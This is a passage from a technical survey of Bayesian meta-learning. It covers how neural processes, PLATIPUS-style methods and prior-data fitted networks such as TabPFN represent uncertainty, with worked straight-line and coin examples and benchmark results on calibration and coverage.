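Bayes' rule, strictly applied, gives the KL term and the data term equal weight, but researchers have multiplied the KL term by a factor, often well below 1. Finn and colleagues used 1.5 for regression, 0.01 for classifying points in the plane and between 0.05 and 0.15 for photographs. They found that larger factors gave more varied samples but modestly lower performance. Ravi and Beatson had to reduce the factor on image tasks to get good results. LLAMA has no KL term, but Grant and colleagues multiplied its curvature penalty by one millionth.

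The KL term sums over every weight, while the data term sums only over the examples. With many thousands of weights and a handful of images, the KL term can outweigh the data term and hold each task's weights at the prior.

A small β makes the posterior too narrow, at least when the optimisation runs to completion, because multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect as counting each data point 1/β times. In the straight-line example, β = 0.1 counts the one context point ten times. The posterior variance of the slope falls from 0.8 to about 0.1, and the epistemic variance of the prediction at x = 3 falls from 7.2 to about 0.9. Since these methods stop after a few steps from the prior, their posteriors narrow less than this, by an amount that depends on the number and size of the steps. Their spread therefore depends partly on settings that researchers tune for benchmark scores.

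The problem is larger for language models. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) applies Ravi and Beatson's method to Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, two open models with 8 and 7 billion weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them as the product of two thin matrices. Four such pairs produce the means and variances of the shared and task-specific weights. Peak memory was only 7.6% higher than with ordinary LoRA.

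On text classification tasks that the models had not trained on, Llama3's accuracy was 64.5% with β = 1. It peaked at 75.2% with β = 10⁻⁸ and fell to 60.6% with β = 10⁻¹⁶, so almost removing the KL term also hurt accuracy. The gain did not come only from the Bayesian method, since non-Bayesian LoRA trained on one task at a time reached 74.5% with Llama3. With Qwen2, however, it reached only 69.6%, against 74.1% for the Bayesian version.

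With β at 10⁻⁸, the KL term acts more like a mild regulariser than like the prior in Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues also draw one sample of the weights during inference, so their predictions do not average over several models. They keep Ravi and Beatson's point estimate of θ, which was justified on the grounds that there are far more tasks than examples in each task. But their main experiment has 34 training tasks with about 2,000 examples each, which is the opposite case, where uncertainty about θ should matter most.

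## How do neural processes predict uncertainty without retraining?

The methods in the previous section adapt a network's weights to each new task, so the spread of their models depends partly on the number and size of the adaptation steps. A neural process keeps its weights fixed after meta-training and takes the context set as an input, as a classifier takes an image. One forward pass turns the context set and a target input into a predictive distribution. This is called amortised inference because the compute-heavy optimisation happens once, in meta-training, instead of for each new task.

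### Encode, average, decode

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced the simplest version. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. An encoder network h turns each context pair into a list of numbers, its code: rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. The model averages the codes: r = (1/n) Σ rᵢ.
3. A decoder network g reads r and a target input x, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for y.

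The average of the context points' codes does not depend on the order of the points, and its length is the same for any number of them. In the regression tests, each code had 128 numbers.

For each training step, the algorithm draws a function from the training family and picks a random number of its points as the context set. It then adjusts the weights of h and g to raise the log probability of all the function's points, including those in the context set. Because the size of the context set varies, training includes many cases in which a few points fit many different curves, and the loss penalizes confident errors there. The weights θ of the two networks hold both what the tasks have in common, which takes the place of a hand-written prior, and the procedure for inferring a new task.

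A Gaussian process is the natural comparison for a neural process. It is a Bayesian model of functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with correlations set by a formula called the kernel. For n context points and m targets, exact Gaussian process inference takes time proportional to (n + m)³, while a conditional neural process takes time proportional to n + m. On curves drawn from a Gaussian process, the network's variance shrank as the context set grew and came close to the exact model's, though the evidence is a plot of a few curves.

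### One variance and independent errors

In the straight-line example, the correct prediction at x = 3 had mean 4.8 and variance 8.2, of which 7.2 was uncertainty about the slope and 1 was noise. With unlimited data and capacity, a conditional neural process would learn to output exactly this mean and variance. *Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes* (Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ideal model of this kind matches the true mean and variance at each target separately.

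But the model outputs the variance of 8.2 as a single number, without separating noise from uncertainty about the slope. It would make the same prediction for a family in which every line had slope 1.6 and the noise variance was 8.2, so the prediction alone doesn't show whether another label would help. One can check this indirectly by adding hypothetical labels to the context set and seeing how far the variance falls.

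The model also treats its targets as independent given r. It samples a curve by drawing each target's value separately, so the result is jagged even if every training curve was smooth. Bruinsma and colleagues measured the resulting error on curves from a Gaussian process, using a convolutional version of the model whose predictions shift with the data when all the inputs shift. The model's normalised KL divergence from the true distribution was 0.41. The exact Gaussian process with its correlations removed scored 0.40, so nearly all of the network's error came from the missing correlations rather than from wrong means or variances.

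### A random variable for the whole task

*Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed summary r with a random one, in a model now called the latent neural process. The encoder and the averaging are the same, but r sets the mean and variance of a Gaussian, q(z | C), and the decoder takes a sample of z as input. This z plays the role of the task parameters φ.

To sample a function, one draws z once and decodes it at every target input. Another draw gives another whole function. Suppose that in the straight-line family z is the slope, with q(z | C) = N(1.6, 0.8). A draw of 2.5 predicts 7.5 at x = 3 and 10 at x = 4. Both are above the mean predictions of 4.8 and 6.4. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also returns: the spread between draws of z is epistemic, and the noise that the model adds after decoding is aleatoric. (Both kinds of neural process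 take the inputs as exact. *DnNP* (2026) starts from this assumption, which fails when, say, the recorded time of a blood test is wrong.)

Training maximises

E_{q(z | C,T)} [ Σ log p(y | x, z) ] − KL( q(z | C,T) ‖ q(z | C) )

where the sum runs over the target points. The first term measures reconstruction. The encoder reads the context and target sets together, the model draws z from the resulting distribution, and the term is high if the decoder then gives the target labels a high probability. The KL term compares this target-informed distribution with the one that the same encoder produces from the context set alone, which is all it will have for a new task. PLATIPUS pairs a target-informed and a context-informed distribution in the same way.

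The KL term also trains the width of q(z | C), as it does PLATIPUS's σ². But σ² is the same for all tasks, while here the encoder computes the variance from the context set, so it can be smaller when the context is more informative. In Garnelo and colleagues' plots, sampled curves varied widely after one context point and were nearly identical after 100.

### Attention, transformers and feeding predictions back

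Neural processes tend to underfit, partly because they summarize the whole context set in one average. Attentive neural processes (2019) let each target input look up the context points most relevant to it. This improves the fit but can make the uncertainty estimates worse. Volpp, Dahlinger and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Bayesian Meta-Learning by Accurate Task Posterior Inference*, trained several models on a family of sine waves and straight lines, then gave each model a single point from a sine wave. The attentive model's sampled curves were almost identical, although many curves fit a single point. A likely reason is that the attention path is deterministic and bypasses the latent variable z, so a decoder that predicts well from that path can largely ignore z.

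Transformer neural processes (Tung Nguyen and Aditya Grover, 2022) use the architecture of language models to process the context points with layers of attention. One variant bases its prediction for each target partly on the targets before it, and another outputs the covariance between targets. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on simulated tables, applies the same idea to ordinary datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, note that attention in the encoder adds computation that grows with the square of the number of context points.

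Bruinsma and colleagues found that a conditional neural process can produce correlated predictions with no change to its architecture or training if it is run autoregressively. The model predicts the first target, samples a value from that prediction, adds the sample to the context set as if it were an observation, and then predicts the next target. In the straight-line example, the prediction at x = 4 starts with mean 6.4 and variance 13.8. If the sample at x = 3 is 8, adding the point (3, 8) to the context changes an ideal model's prediction at x = 4 to mean 10.1 and variance 2.6. Repeating the procedure many times gives pairs of values at x = 3 and x = 4 with the correct correlation of 0.9.

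The improvement was large. On the Gaussian process curves, the divergence from the truth fell from 0.41 to 0.01. On sawtooth functions, the log-likelihood per point rose from 2.38 to 3.60, while the better of two latent models reached 3.51. On filling in part of one channel of a brain recording, the log-likelihood rose from −2.07 to −0.63. On simulated cloud cover over Antarctica, it rose from 0.58 to 0.88 while the mean absolute error stayed at 13.01 percentage points, so the gain came entirely from better uncertainty estimates.

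To estimate epistemic uncertainty, one can sample many noisy values in the same way, return them to the model as context and take its mean prediction. The noise averages out, leaving a smooth function. Repeating this gives different functions, and how much they differ is the estimate.

Autoregressive use needs a forward pass for every target, which can be prohibitive for large target sets. The order and spacing of the targets also change the answer. Bruinsma and colleagues chose random orders and warn against using many more targets than the context sets in training had points, because the model would then be reading context sets of an unfamiliar size. They compare four classes of neural process:

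| Class | Same answer whatever the order and number of targets | Correlated targets | Non-Gaussian predictions | Training without approximating the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian (outputs a covariance) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditional, run autoregressively | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Adding a point is not Bayesian conditioning

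A Bayesian model has one joint distribution over all outcomes and updates on a new observation by conditioning that distribution on it. A conditional neural process instead encodes the context set again with the new point included, and nothing in its training guarantees that its predictions agree with any single joint distribution. Garnelo and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018, and later authors mostly replied that the models work well anyway.

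Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, put a number on the discrepancy. Let C⁺ be the context set C plus a new point (x\*, y\*), and let x† be a target input. The model's joint prediction from C treats y\* and y† as independent, so conditioning it on y\* leaves the prediction for y† unchanged. Encoding C⁺ does change it. Young defines the consistency gap as the KL divergence between the two answers:

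Δ = KL( p(y† | x†, C⁺) ‖ p(y† | x†, C) )

With a constant output variance σ² and a decoder that is linear in r, the gap obeys

Δ ≤ 2 B_W² B_h² / ( σ² (n + 1)² )

where B_h bounds the length of any code and B_W bounds the size of the decoder's weights. The proof is short. A new code changes the average of n codes by at most 2B_h/(n + 1). The mean prediction therefore moves by an amount of order 1/n, and the KL divergence between two nearby Gaussians grows with the square of the distance between them. Young extends the rate to any decoder whose outputs change at a limited rate as r changes, provided that the variance stays above some minimum. The rate cannot be improved in general. A model whose context outputs are all negative and whose new output is positive reaches the bound exactly.

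With all constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.5 nats for one context point, 0.056 for five and 0.0002 for a hundred. Young concludes that the inconsistency is negligible above about fifty points and most severe below ten, the few-shot setting that meta-learning is meant for.

These numbers need care because the gap does not measure distance from correct Bayesian inference. Young remarks that a gap of zero would mean that the model ignores new evidence entirely. In the straight-line example, even a model that always outputs the exact Bayesian prediction for each target has a nonzero gap. When the point (3, 8) joins the context set, the model's prediction at x = 4 goes from N(6.4, 13.8) to N(10.1, 2.6), exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the gap is 0.94 nats. This contradicts Young's other description of the gap, as a measure of how far an update departs from what any valid conditioning rule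 could produce.

The theorem bounds how far one new point can move a prediction, but a small gap can be a fault. If a hundred context points lie close to x = 0, they give almost no information about the slope, and one point at x = 3 should change the predictions a great deal. A model that averages its codes can respond properly only if its decoder is very sensitive to small changes in r, which makes the constants in the bound large.

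The result also covers only conditional models that average their codes. Young leaves open the questions of latent and attentive versions and of how the gap affects uses such as optimisation. The numerical checks used one-component codes and hand-built decoders, not trained networks. A more direct test of consistency would predict two targets autoregressively in both orders and compare the joint probabilities, which are equal for any Bayesian model. For sequential decisions, where predictions must agree over time, Young advises large context sets or an architecture that is consistent by construction.

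### The prior that the objective leaves out

The latent neural process has a different problem in its training objective. Garnelo and colleagues start from a variational bound that contains p(z | C), the true distribution of z given the context set, which follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule. This distribution is intractable for a neural decoder, so they replace it with the encoder's approximation, q(z | C).

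Wang, Federici and van Hoof (2025), in *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization*, argue that this makes the objective invalid, because raising it no longer guarantees a higher probability for the target labels. That is slightly too strong, because the same formula, as Volpp and colleagues write it, is a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the target labels when it draws z from q(z | C), which is how it predicts in practice. But the bound can be loose. It is tight only if the target-informed distribution matches what Bayes' rule would produce from q(z | C) and the target labels, and a single encoder with a simple Gaussian output rarely achieves that. Raising a loose bound may tighten it without improving the predictions.

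One alternative drops the KL term, draws several values of z from q(z | C) and maximises the logarithm of the average probability that they give the target labels. *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning* (Ashman, Rochussen and Weller, 2023) summarises the argument for it, which is that the usual objective may waste capacity on making the two distributions of z agree when the aim is good predictions. The experimental results are mixed. When Bruinsma and colleagues trained the same latent model both ways, the usual objective did better on Gaussian process curves (a divergence of 0.06 against 0.25) and on sawtooth functions with one input, but worse on the brain recordings.

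Wang and colleagues' remedy uses expectation maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden variables. It alternates between estimating the hidden variable and updating the model. For each training task:

1. Draw several values of z from the context-informed distribution.
2. Give each one a weight in proportion to the probability it assigns to the target labels, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
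3. Holding the weights fixed, change the networks to raise the weighted average of log p(T | z) + log p(z | C).

The last step improves the decoder and moves the context-informed distribution towards the values of z that explained the targets well. The exact method guarantees that no round lowers the probability of the training targets. The practical version estimates the weights from a limited number of draws, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

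Wang and colleagues tested the method on functions drawn from Gaussian processes with three kernels, using 1,000 new functions in each of five runs. The figures are average log-likelihoods of the target points, and higher is better.

| Training objective | Matérn kernel | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, usual objective | −0.225 | −0.183 | −0.611 |
| Latent, average over draws | 0.303 | 0.439 | −0.547 |
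| Latent, expectation maximisation | 0.305 | 0.493 | −0.532 |
| Conditional (no z) | 0.295 | 0.463 | −0.533 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.821 | 1.18 | 0.833 |

The new objective clearly beats the usual one, so the usual objective was hurting the latent model. But the conditional model, which has no random variable, does almost as well as the latent model trained with the new objective, and the differences between them are about the size of the variation between runs. All the networks score far below the exact model. The ranking was the same when the networks filled in missing image pixels, and the new objective's lead over the conditional model was again modest. Wang and colleagues prove that their method reduces to the conditional model when it uses a single draw of z, so its advantage depends on using several draws.

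### More accurate posteriors for the task

The usual q(z | C) is a Gaussian with a single peak and independent components, so even a perfect objective cannot make it fit a distribution with a different shape. *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes* (2023) also points out this limitation. *Bayesian Meta-Learning for Probabilistic Modeling and Optimization* (Volpp, 2024) argues that averaging the codes handles ambiguous tasks poorly because it gives every context point the same weight, regardless of how much the point reveals about the task.

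A plain average of the codes also discards the number of context points. In the straight-line family, suppose one context set contains a single measurement of 2 at x = 1 and another contains four. Their averaged codes are identical, so the predictions are too, but the correct epistemic variance at x = 3 is 7.2 for the first set and 2.1 for the second.

Bayesian context aggregation (Volpp et al., 2021) fixes both problems. The encoder turns each context point into a noisy measurement of z with its own variance, and the model combines these measurements with the prior by adding precisions, as in the worked example for the slope. Informative points get a small variance and therefore a large weight, and adding more points always narrows the distribution.

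The 2023 paper by Volpp and colleagues replaces the Gaussian with a mixture of several Gaussians, each of which can represent correlations. They fit a separate mixture to each task, using an optimiser that limits how far the distribution can move in one step. After a single point from a sine wave of unknown amplitude and phase, the fitted mixture had three components with weights of 34%, 31% and 34%, and every sampled curve was a sine wave that passed close to the point. On sine waves and on the mixed family of sines and lines, the method had higher likelihoods and lower errors than five other neural processes, including two attentive ones and one with Bayesian aggregation. The method is not amortised, so each new task needs its own optimisation, as in MAML, although over a short vector z rather than a network's weights.

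Rochussen and Fortuin keep the single pass but make z much larger by having it consist of all the decoder's weights. For every context point and every layer, an inference network outputs a pseudo-observation, which consists of a guess at what the layer should compute for that point and a noise level. Given these pseudo-observations, the formula for Bayesian linear regression gives the exact posterior over the layer's weights. The model samples the first layer's weights, uses them to compute the posterior for the second layer, and continues this way to the output. Since each update is exact given the pseudo-observations, processing a large context set in batches gives the same posterior as processing it all at once. The training objective adds the log probability of the target labels to a variational bound for the context set, so it rewards accurate inference as well as good predictions.

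Rochussen and Fortuin checked the posterior on data generated from the model's own prior. For such data, one can estimate the true probability of the data and therefore the KL divergence from the true posterior. The amortised posterior was close to the true one and better than those of several methods that optimise a Gaussian over the weights for each dataset. Even with a learned prior, the choice of inference method considerably affected predictions. Their method scales poorly with network width, and they leave its performance as a general-purpose neural process to later work.

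Their design also helps when training tasks are few. An ordinary neural process uses the same weights to encode the prior and carry out the inference, so restraining an overfitted prior also weakens the inference. Their design gives the two separate parameters, so one can fix part of the prior at a standard broad Gaussian and learn the rest. In one experiment, the only two training tasks were predicting the age of male and of female abalone from body measurements. Fully flexible neural processes overfitted when tested on infant abalone, and the best model learned 80% of its prior. On a gene-expression problem with ten training tasks, the best model learned half of its prior.

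## What uncertainty does a network pretrained on simulated datasets report?

A neural process learns its prior from its training tasks, and real tasks are often scarce. One solution is to write a program that generates as many synthetic tasks as training needs. The program then serves as the prior. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, called networks trained this way prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The best-known is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others.

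### Training on invented datasets

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a task from the prior, such as a random curve or a random neural network.
2. Generate a dataset from the task and hide the labels of some of its points.
3. Give a transformer the labelled points D as context. For each hidden label y at input x, it outputs a distribution q(y | x, D).
4. Change the transformer's weights to reduce the log loss, −log q(y | x, D).

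After training on millions of such datasets, the network keeps its weights fixed and takes a real dataset as context, as a neural process does. For numerical labels, it outputs a probability for each of many bins, so a prediction can have several peaks.

A coin example shows why the log loss leads to Bayesian predictions. Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the context is a single flip that came up heads. Among the simulated coins with this context, two thirds land heads on the next flip, because coins that favour heads are more likely to have produced the first one. If the network predicts heads with probability q, its average loss on these coins is −(2/3) ln q − (1/3) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 2/3. This is the posterior predictive probability, and training the network to predict it doesn't require computing a posterior.

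The general argument is the same. The expected loss equals

E[ H(p(y | x, D)) + KL( p(y | x, D) ‖ q(y | x, D) ) ]

where p is the true posterior predictive under the prior and the average runs over simulated datasets. The network cannot change the entropy H, so reducing the loss reduces the KL divergence, which is zero only if q matches p. The statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 that the posterior predictive is the best forecast in this average sense.

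The argument assumes a sufficiently flexible network and complete training. The loss is an average over the prior, so datasets that the prior rarely generates have little influence on the weights, and the network can be badly wrong on them while barely raising the loss.

Müller and colleagues compared the PFN's predictions with those of Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is available, and the predicted means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from it. When the settings of the Gaussian process were also unknown, so that no exact answer was available, the PFN scored better than the two standard approximations and ran at least 200 times faster.

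TabPFN applies the method with a much broader prior, mainly random causal models and random neural networks. Its predictions approximate the posterior predictive under that prior, which may not resemble a given hospital's records. The released software also departs from the theory. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) note in *TabMGP* that version 2 rescales its outputs with a temperature of 0.9 by default, which would turn a two-class probability of 0.90 into 0.92. Later versions include fine-tuning on real datasets, so their prior no longer comes only from the simulator.

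### The same forecast from ignorance and from knowledge

For the coin with the uniform prior, the predicted chance of heads is 0.5 both before any flip and after 500 heads in 1,000 flips. Both predictions are correct, but the distribution over the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.289 in the first case and 0.016 in the second. The total uncertainty about the next flip, measured as entropy, is one bit in both cases. That flip would provide 0.28 bits of information about the bias of the untested coin, but only about 0.0007 bits about that of the well-tested one.

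Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that the uncertainty estimates that come with a PFN's prediction, which publications on PFNs often advertise, cover only total uncertainty. Like a conditional neural process, a PFN does not separate noise from uncertainty about the task, and it treats the targets as independent. It therefore gives no error bar for a quantity such as the average outcome at x.

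The missing information is still present in how the predictions change with new data. Before any flip, adding one head to the context raises the predicted chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.667. After 1,000 balanced flips, adding one head raises it only to 0.5005. For a coin, the variance of the bias equals the predicted chance of two heads in a row minus the square of the predicted chance of one head. For the untested coin, that is 1/2 × 2/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.289.

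The same calculation for the well-tested coin gives 0.016, but only if the network gets the 0.0005 shift in its prediction right. A network that left its prediction at 0.5 would imply no uncertainty about the coin's bias, and ordinary tests of its forecasts would not reveal the mistake.

### Simulating the data that has not arrived

The martingale posterior, which Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker published in 2023, extends this idea from one extra observation to hundreds or thousands:

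1. Run the network autoregressively, as with neural processes, until its own sampled labels have made the dataset long.
2. Compute the quantity of interest, such as a mean or a regression coefficient, from the long dataset.
3. Go back to the original context and start again, many times.

The spread of the results is the epistemic uncertainty. For the untested coin, the first few simulated flips push the runs in different directions, and the runs settle on fractions of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1. Runs that start from 500 heads in 1,000 flips all settle near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.016. If the predictions are exactly Bayesian, a theorem by Joseph Doob shows that the procedure recovers the ordinary posterior.

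Stopping the simulation early makes the resulting distribution too narrow. If each run from the well-tested coin stops after 1,000 simulated flips, the final predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.011.

Feeding a Bayesian model its own samples should not change its prediction on average. This is the martingale property behind the name. After one head, the predicted probability of heads for the coin is 2/3. A simulated head raises it to 3/4 and a simulated tail lowers it to 1/2, and the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is again 2/3. Trained transformers satisfy this property only approximately, and small drifts can add up over hundreds of steps.

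### One call to the network, or hundreds

Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, avoid the drift by using TabPFN only once, to predict the label distribution at one input x. A fixed formula with the martingale property then updates that distribution, moving some probability towards the sampled label at each step. The steps shrink at a rate that depends on the number of rows and features. Nagler and Rügamer also enlarge the steps to make up for stopping early. Without this correction, intervals from 200 rows, 10 features and 1,000 simulated labels would be almost 40% too narrow.

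The drawback is that the error bar doesn't depend on how the network responds to new data, which is where the missing information was in the coin example. Two patients in the same dataset with the same predicted distribution get the same error bar, even if one has many similar patients in the table and the other has none.

In simulations with 50 to 800 rows and up to 20 features, the network's 90% intervals had roughly the right coverage, though it fell to about 80% in some settings with 50 rows. The exact Bayesian intervals narrowed much faster as data accumulated, though they were computed using the true model.

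On eight real datasets, the true answer was unknown, so Nagler and Rügamer trained on 20% of each dataset and used a second network, given the other 80% as context, in place of the true answer. Coverage for the 90th percentile of the outcome ranged from 79% to 99% with TabPFN and from 57% to 90% with a bootstrap, which reruns TabPFN on resampled rows. These figures measure agreement with a network of the same kind that was given more data, so they would not reveal an error that both networks share.

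TabMGP, the method of Ng and colleagues, adds simulated rows to a table, usually 500. It draws each new row's features from the rows already in the table and its label from TabPFN, then fits a linear or logistic regression to the real and simulated rows together. One hundred such runs give a distribution over the regression coefficients. Ng and colleagues tested the method on 11 synthetic and 19 real problems, with 20 to 200 observed rows, 100 repetitions each and a target coverage of 95%.

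| Problems | Coverage of TabMGP's sets |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, synthetic (7) | 99–100% |
| Linear regression, real (9) | 90–100% |
| Logistic regression, synthetic (4) | 78–91% |
| Logistic regression, real (10) | 87–100% |

Ng and colleagues report that TabMGP often beat standard Bayesian inference, whose credible sets covered the truth only 9% of the time on a wine dataset. But that baseline took its prior from the same data it then analysed, so it counted the data twice. With a broad prior, ordinary Bayesian inference covered the truth at least 96% of the time on every problem, though its posterior variance was usually larger than TabMGP's, about three times as large on the wine data. TabMGP's advantage is therefore its smaller credible sets, but on some classification problems they are too small.

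Ng and colleagues list two failures: low coverage in classification when there are few rows per coefficient, and slow convergence. A few runs diverged, typically because the observed rows were too alike. They recommend checking that the coefficients settle as the simulated dataset grows. In their tests, TabPFN appeared to violate even a relaxed version of the martingale property, though numerical error may explain this. They argue that such conditions are stricter than necessary, given the good coverage. Sampling is also slow, taking roughly 70 seconds per sample for class labels and 200 seconds for numerical ones.

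### Shortcuts without simulation

Fortini and colleagues estimate the epistemic variance from the real data alone. They give the network the context one row at a time and record each change Δₖ in its prediction. The variance is approximately (1/n²) Σ k²Δₖ². For a fair coin, the k-th flip moves the prediction by about 0.5/k, so each term in the sum is about 0.25 and the variance is about 0.25/n. For 1,000 flips, that again gives a standard deviation of 0.016. On a transformer trained only on coins, the estimate closely matched the exact posterior after 200 flips.

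In simulations with TabPFN and 10 features, 95% bands for a whole set of test points covered the truth in 96–100% of trials with 1,000 rows of data, but in only 48–88% with 200 rows. The approximation relies on long contexts, so it is weakest when data is scarce and epistemic uncertainty matters most. Fortini and colleagues could not check whether TabPFN satisfies the approximation's assumptions.

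In the same experiments, the bands that Nagler and Rügamer's method gave for the whole set never covered the truth on count data with 500 rows or more. The method's convergence proof assumes a continuous outcome, but counts are discrete.

Fortini and colleagues' split can also mislead far from the data. In two toy problems, TabPFN's predictions there reverted to equal probabilities for all classes, and the method classed nearly all of this uncertainty as noise. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could help keep a search close to known examples, but it would hide the most informative places to collect new data.

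The bootstrap is the obvious alternative, but Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) observed in *TabCUQ* that it may substantially overestimate how much predictions vary with the sample of rows. Its intervals can still miss the truth too often, because resampling does not correct bias in the predictions. *TabCUQ* instead adds noise to the observed outcomes, reruns the network, and accounts for this bias separately.

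Another option is to train the network to output the posterior over parameters. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues did this for standard statistical models in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) and obtained samples similar in quality to those from conventional methods. This approach requires choosing the statistical model, and therefore which parameters to infer, before training.

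*Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) uses a frozen TabPFN v2 to infer the parameters of scientific simulators. The network's internal representations often contained good information about each parameter separately, but the resulting posteriors could be inaccurate in how the parameters vary together.

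### How good are the forecasts themselves?

Several evaluations in 2026 tested the total uncertainty that tabular networks report. A good result on these tests does not show that a network can tell the two coins apart.

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, June 2026) compares TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, both with default settings. The comparison uses six mathematical test functions with 4 to 40 inputs and two real datasets, Elevators and Pumadyn. The score for a 95% interval is its width plus a penalty for each outcome outside it, in units of the outcome's standard deviation. Lower scores are better. The table gives some of the median scores over 20 runs, with the low-noise setting for the test functions.

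| Problem | Inputs | Training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 1.567 | 0.656 |
| Buckling | 4 | 160 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| Wing Weight | 10 | 400 | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.588 | 0.500 |
| Griewank | 40 | 1,600 | 0.047 | 0.970 |
| Elevators | 18 | 720 | 1.685 | 1.327 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 1,280 | 0.950 | 1.137 |

Neither method was consistently better. The Gaussian process did well where its smoothness assumption suited the function, and changing that assumption improved its results considerably on Rosenbrock. Johnson and colleagues found no settings that meaningfully improved TabPFN.

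The two methods also failed in different ways. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast, the penalty makes up about 16% of the score. On Buckling with 40 points, it made up 97% of the Gaussian process's score, so the intervals were far too narrow. For TabPFN, it was close to zero on Buckling and Wing Weight, which suggests the intervals were too wide. For a doctor, overly wide intervals are a safer calibration error than overly narrow ones.

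*High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion about classification. The study compared the first two versions of TabPFN and two similar networks, TabICL and Mitra, with boosted decision trees and other standard methods on 112 datasets. It applied conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn probabilities into sets of classes that contain the right answer 90% of the time on average. It then grouped the test cases by set size and measured coverage, the share of sets containing the right answer, in the worst group. The pretrained networks separated the classes better, but their worst-group coverage was about 50%, compared with about 54% for the trees. On 20 synthetic datasets with heavy noise, it was 61% for the networks and 84% for the trees.

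The result on the 112 datasets is weak evidence of unreliability. The gap is small compared with the variation between datasets, and a nearest-neighbour method had the best score, 64%, even though it was the worst at separating the classes. A minimum over groups also depends heavily on groups with few cases.

The pretrained networks did better than other methods in the broadest test, which includes much newer networks. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 11 tabular foundation models, including TabPFN versions 2 to 3.5, on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. The baselines were boosted trees, a conventional neural network and BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small trees. In classification, every pretrained network except an older version of one ranked ahead of all the baselines on calibration. In regression, the seven that output full distributions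 had 90% intervals that covered close to 90% of the true values and were narrower than BART's.

Average coverage can be adequate even when the intervals fail for some groups, so Zhao and colleagues also searched for the slice of the data with the worst coverage and measured coverage there on held-out points. Every model's coverage was lower in this slice than on average, though only slightly for TabPFN v3.5. None of the nine forms of conformal correction they tried reliably closed this gap. In regression, accuracy was not a guide to calibration, because coverage errors were larger in datasets with few training rows per feature, while accuracy depended on other properties, such as how strongly the features were related to the outcome.

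Real datasets record outcomes but not the true probability for each case, so *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used simulated patients, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Even 3,000 patients did not guarantee good calibration for any model, pretrained or classical. On one measure of overconfidence, the pretrained networks matched a penalised logistic regression, within a preset margin, in 36 or 37 of 48 scenarios. After recalibration on 500 local patients, every network was equivalent to the logistic regression with the same recalibration.

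## Can these methods represent several explanations of an ambiguous task?

A forecast can be well calibrated on average without showing that two very different rules fit the data. If a patient's few test results suggest either of two illnesses, a doctor needs the probability of each rather than a compromise between them. PLATIPUS and Bayesian MAML can provide this by returning several fitted models, and a latent neural process can by drawing its random variable z several times. Early tests checked whether the draws looked plausible and varied. Only a few tests, most of them from 2025 and 2026, compare the draws with a known correct answer.

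### Lines, sine waves and circles

Finn and colleagues first tried PLATIPUS on the toy family that mixes lines and sine waves. The waves had amplitudes between 0.1 and 5, the lines had slopes between −3 and 3, and the context set was five noisy points. If the points lie close together, a line and a piece of a wave may fit them equally well. Each sampled curve was a line or a wave, and the curves spread out more where the points left more doubt about the function.

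In the circle problem, where the context set is a single point inside an unknown circle, PLATIPUS drew roughly circular boundaries of many sizes and positions.

Both results are plots of a few tasks, so they show that the samples are plausible but not that each kind of explanation appears as often as it should. For the circles, the correct distribution of radii depends on how the example was chosen. If it is a random point from inside the circle, all radii between 0.1 and 2 remain about equally probable, with an average of 1.05. If it is a random point of the plane that happened to fall inside the circle, larger circles become more probable in proportion to their area, and the average radius is about 1.5. The plots can't show which of these distributions the samples match, if either.

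### Faces with three possible labels

A larger test used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as "wearing hat" or "eyeglasses". In each meta-training task, the positive images had both of two chosen attributes and the negative images had neither. Finn and colleagues drew these pairs from 25 attributes and kept 10 others for testing.

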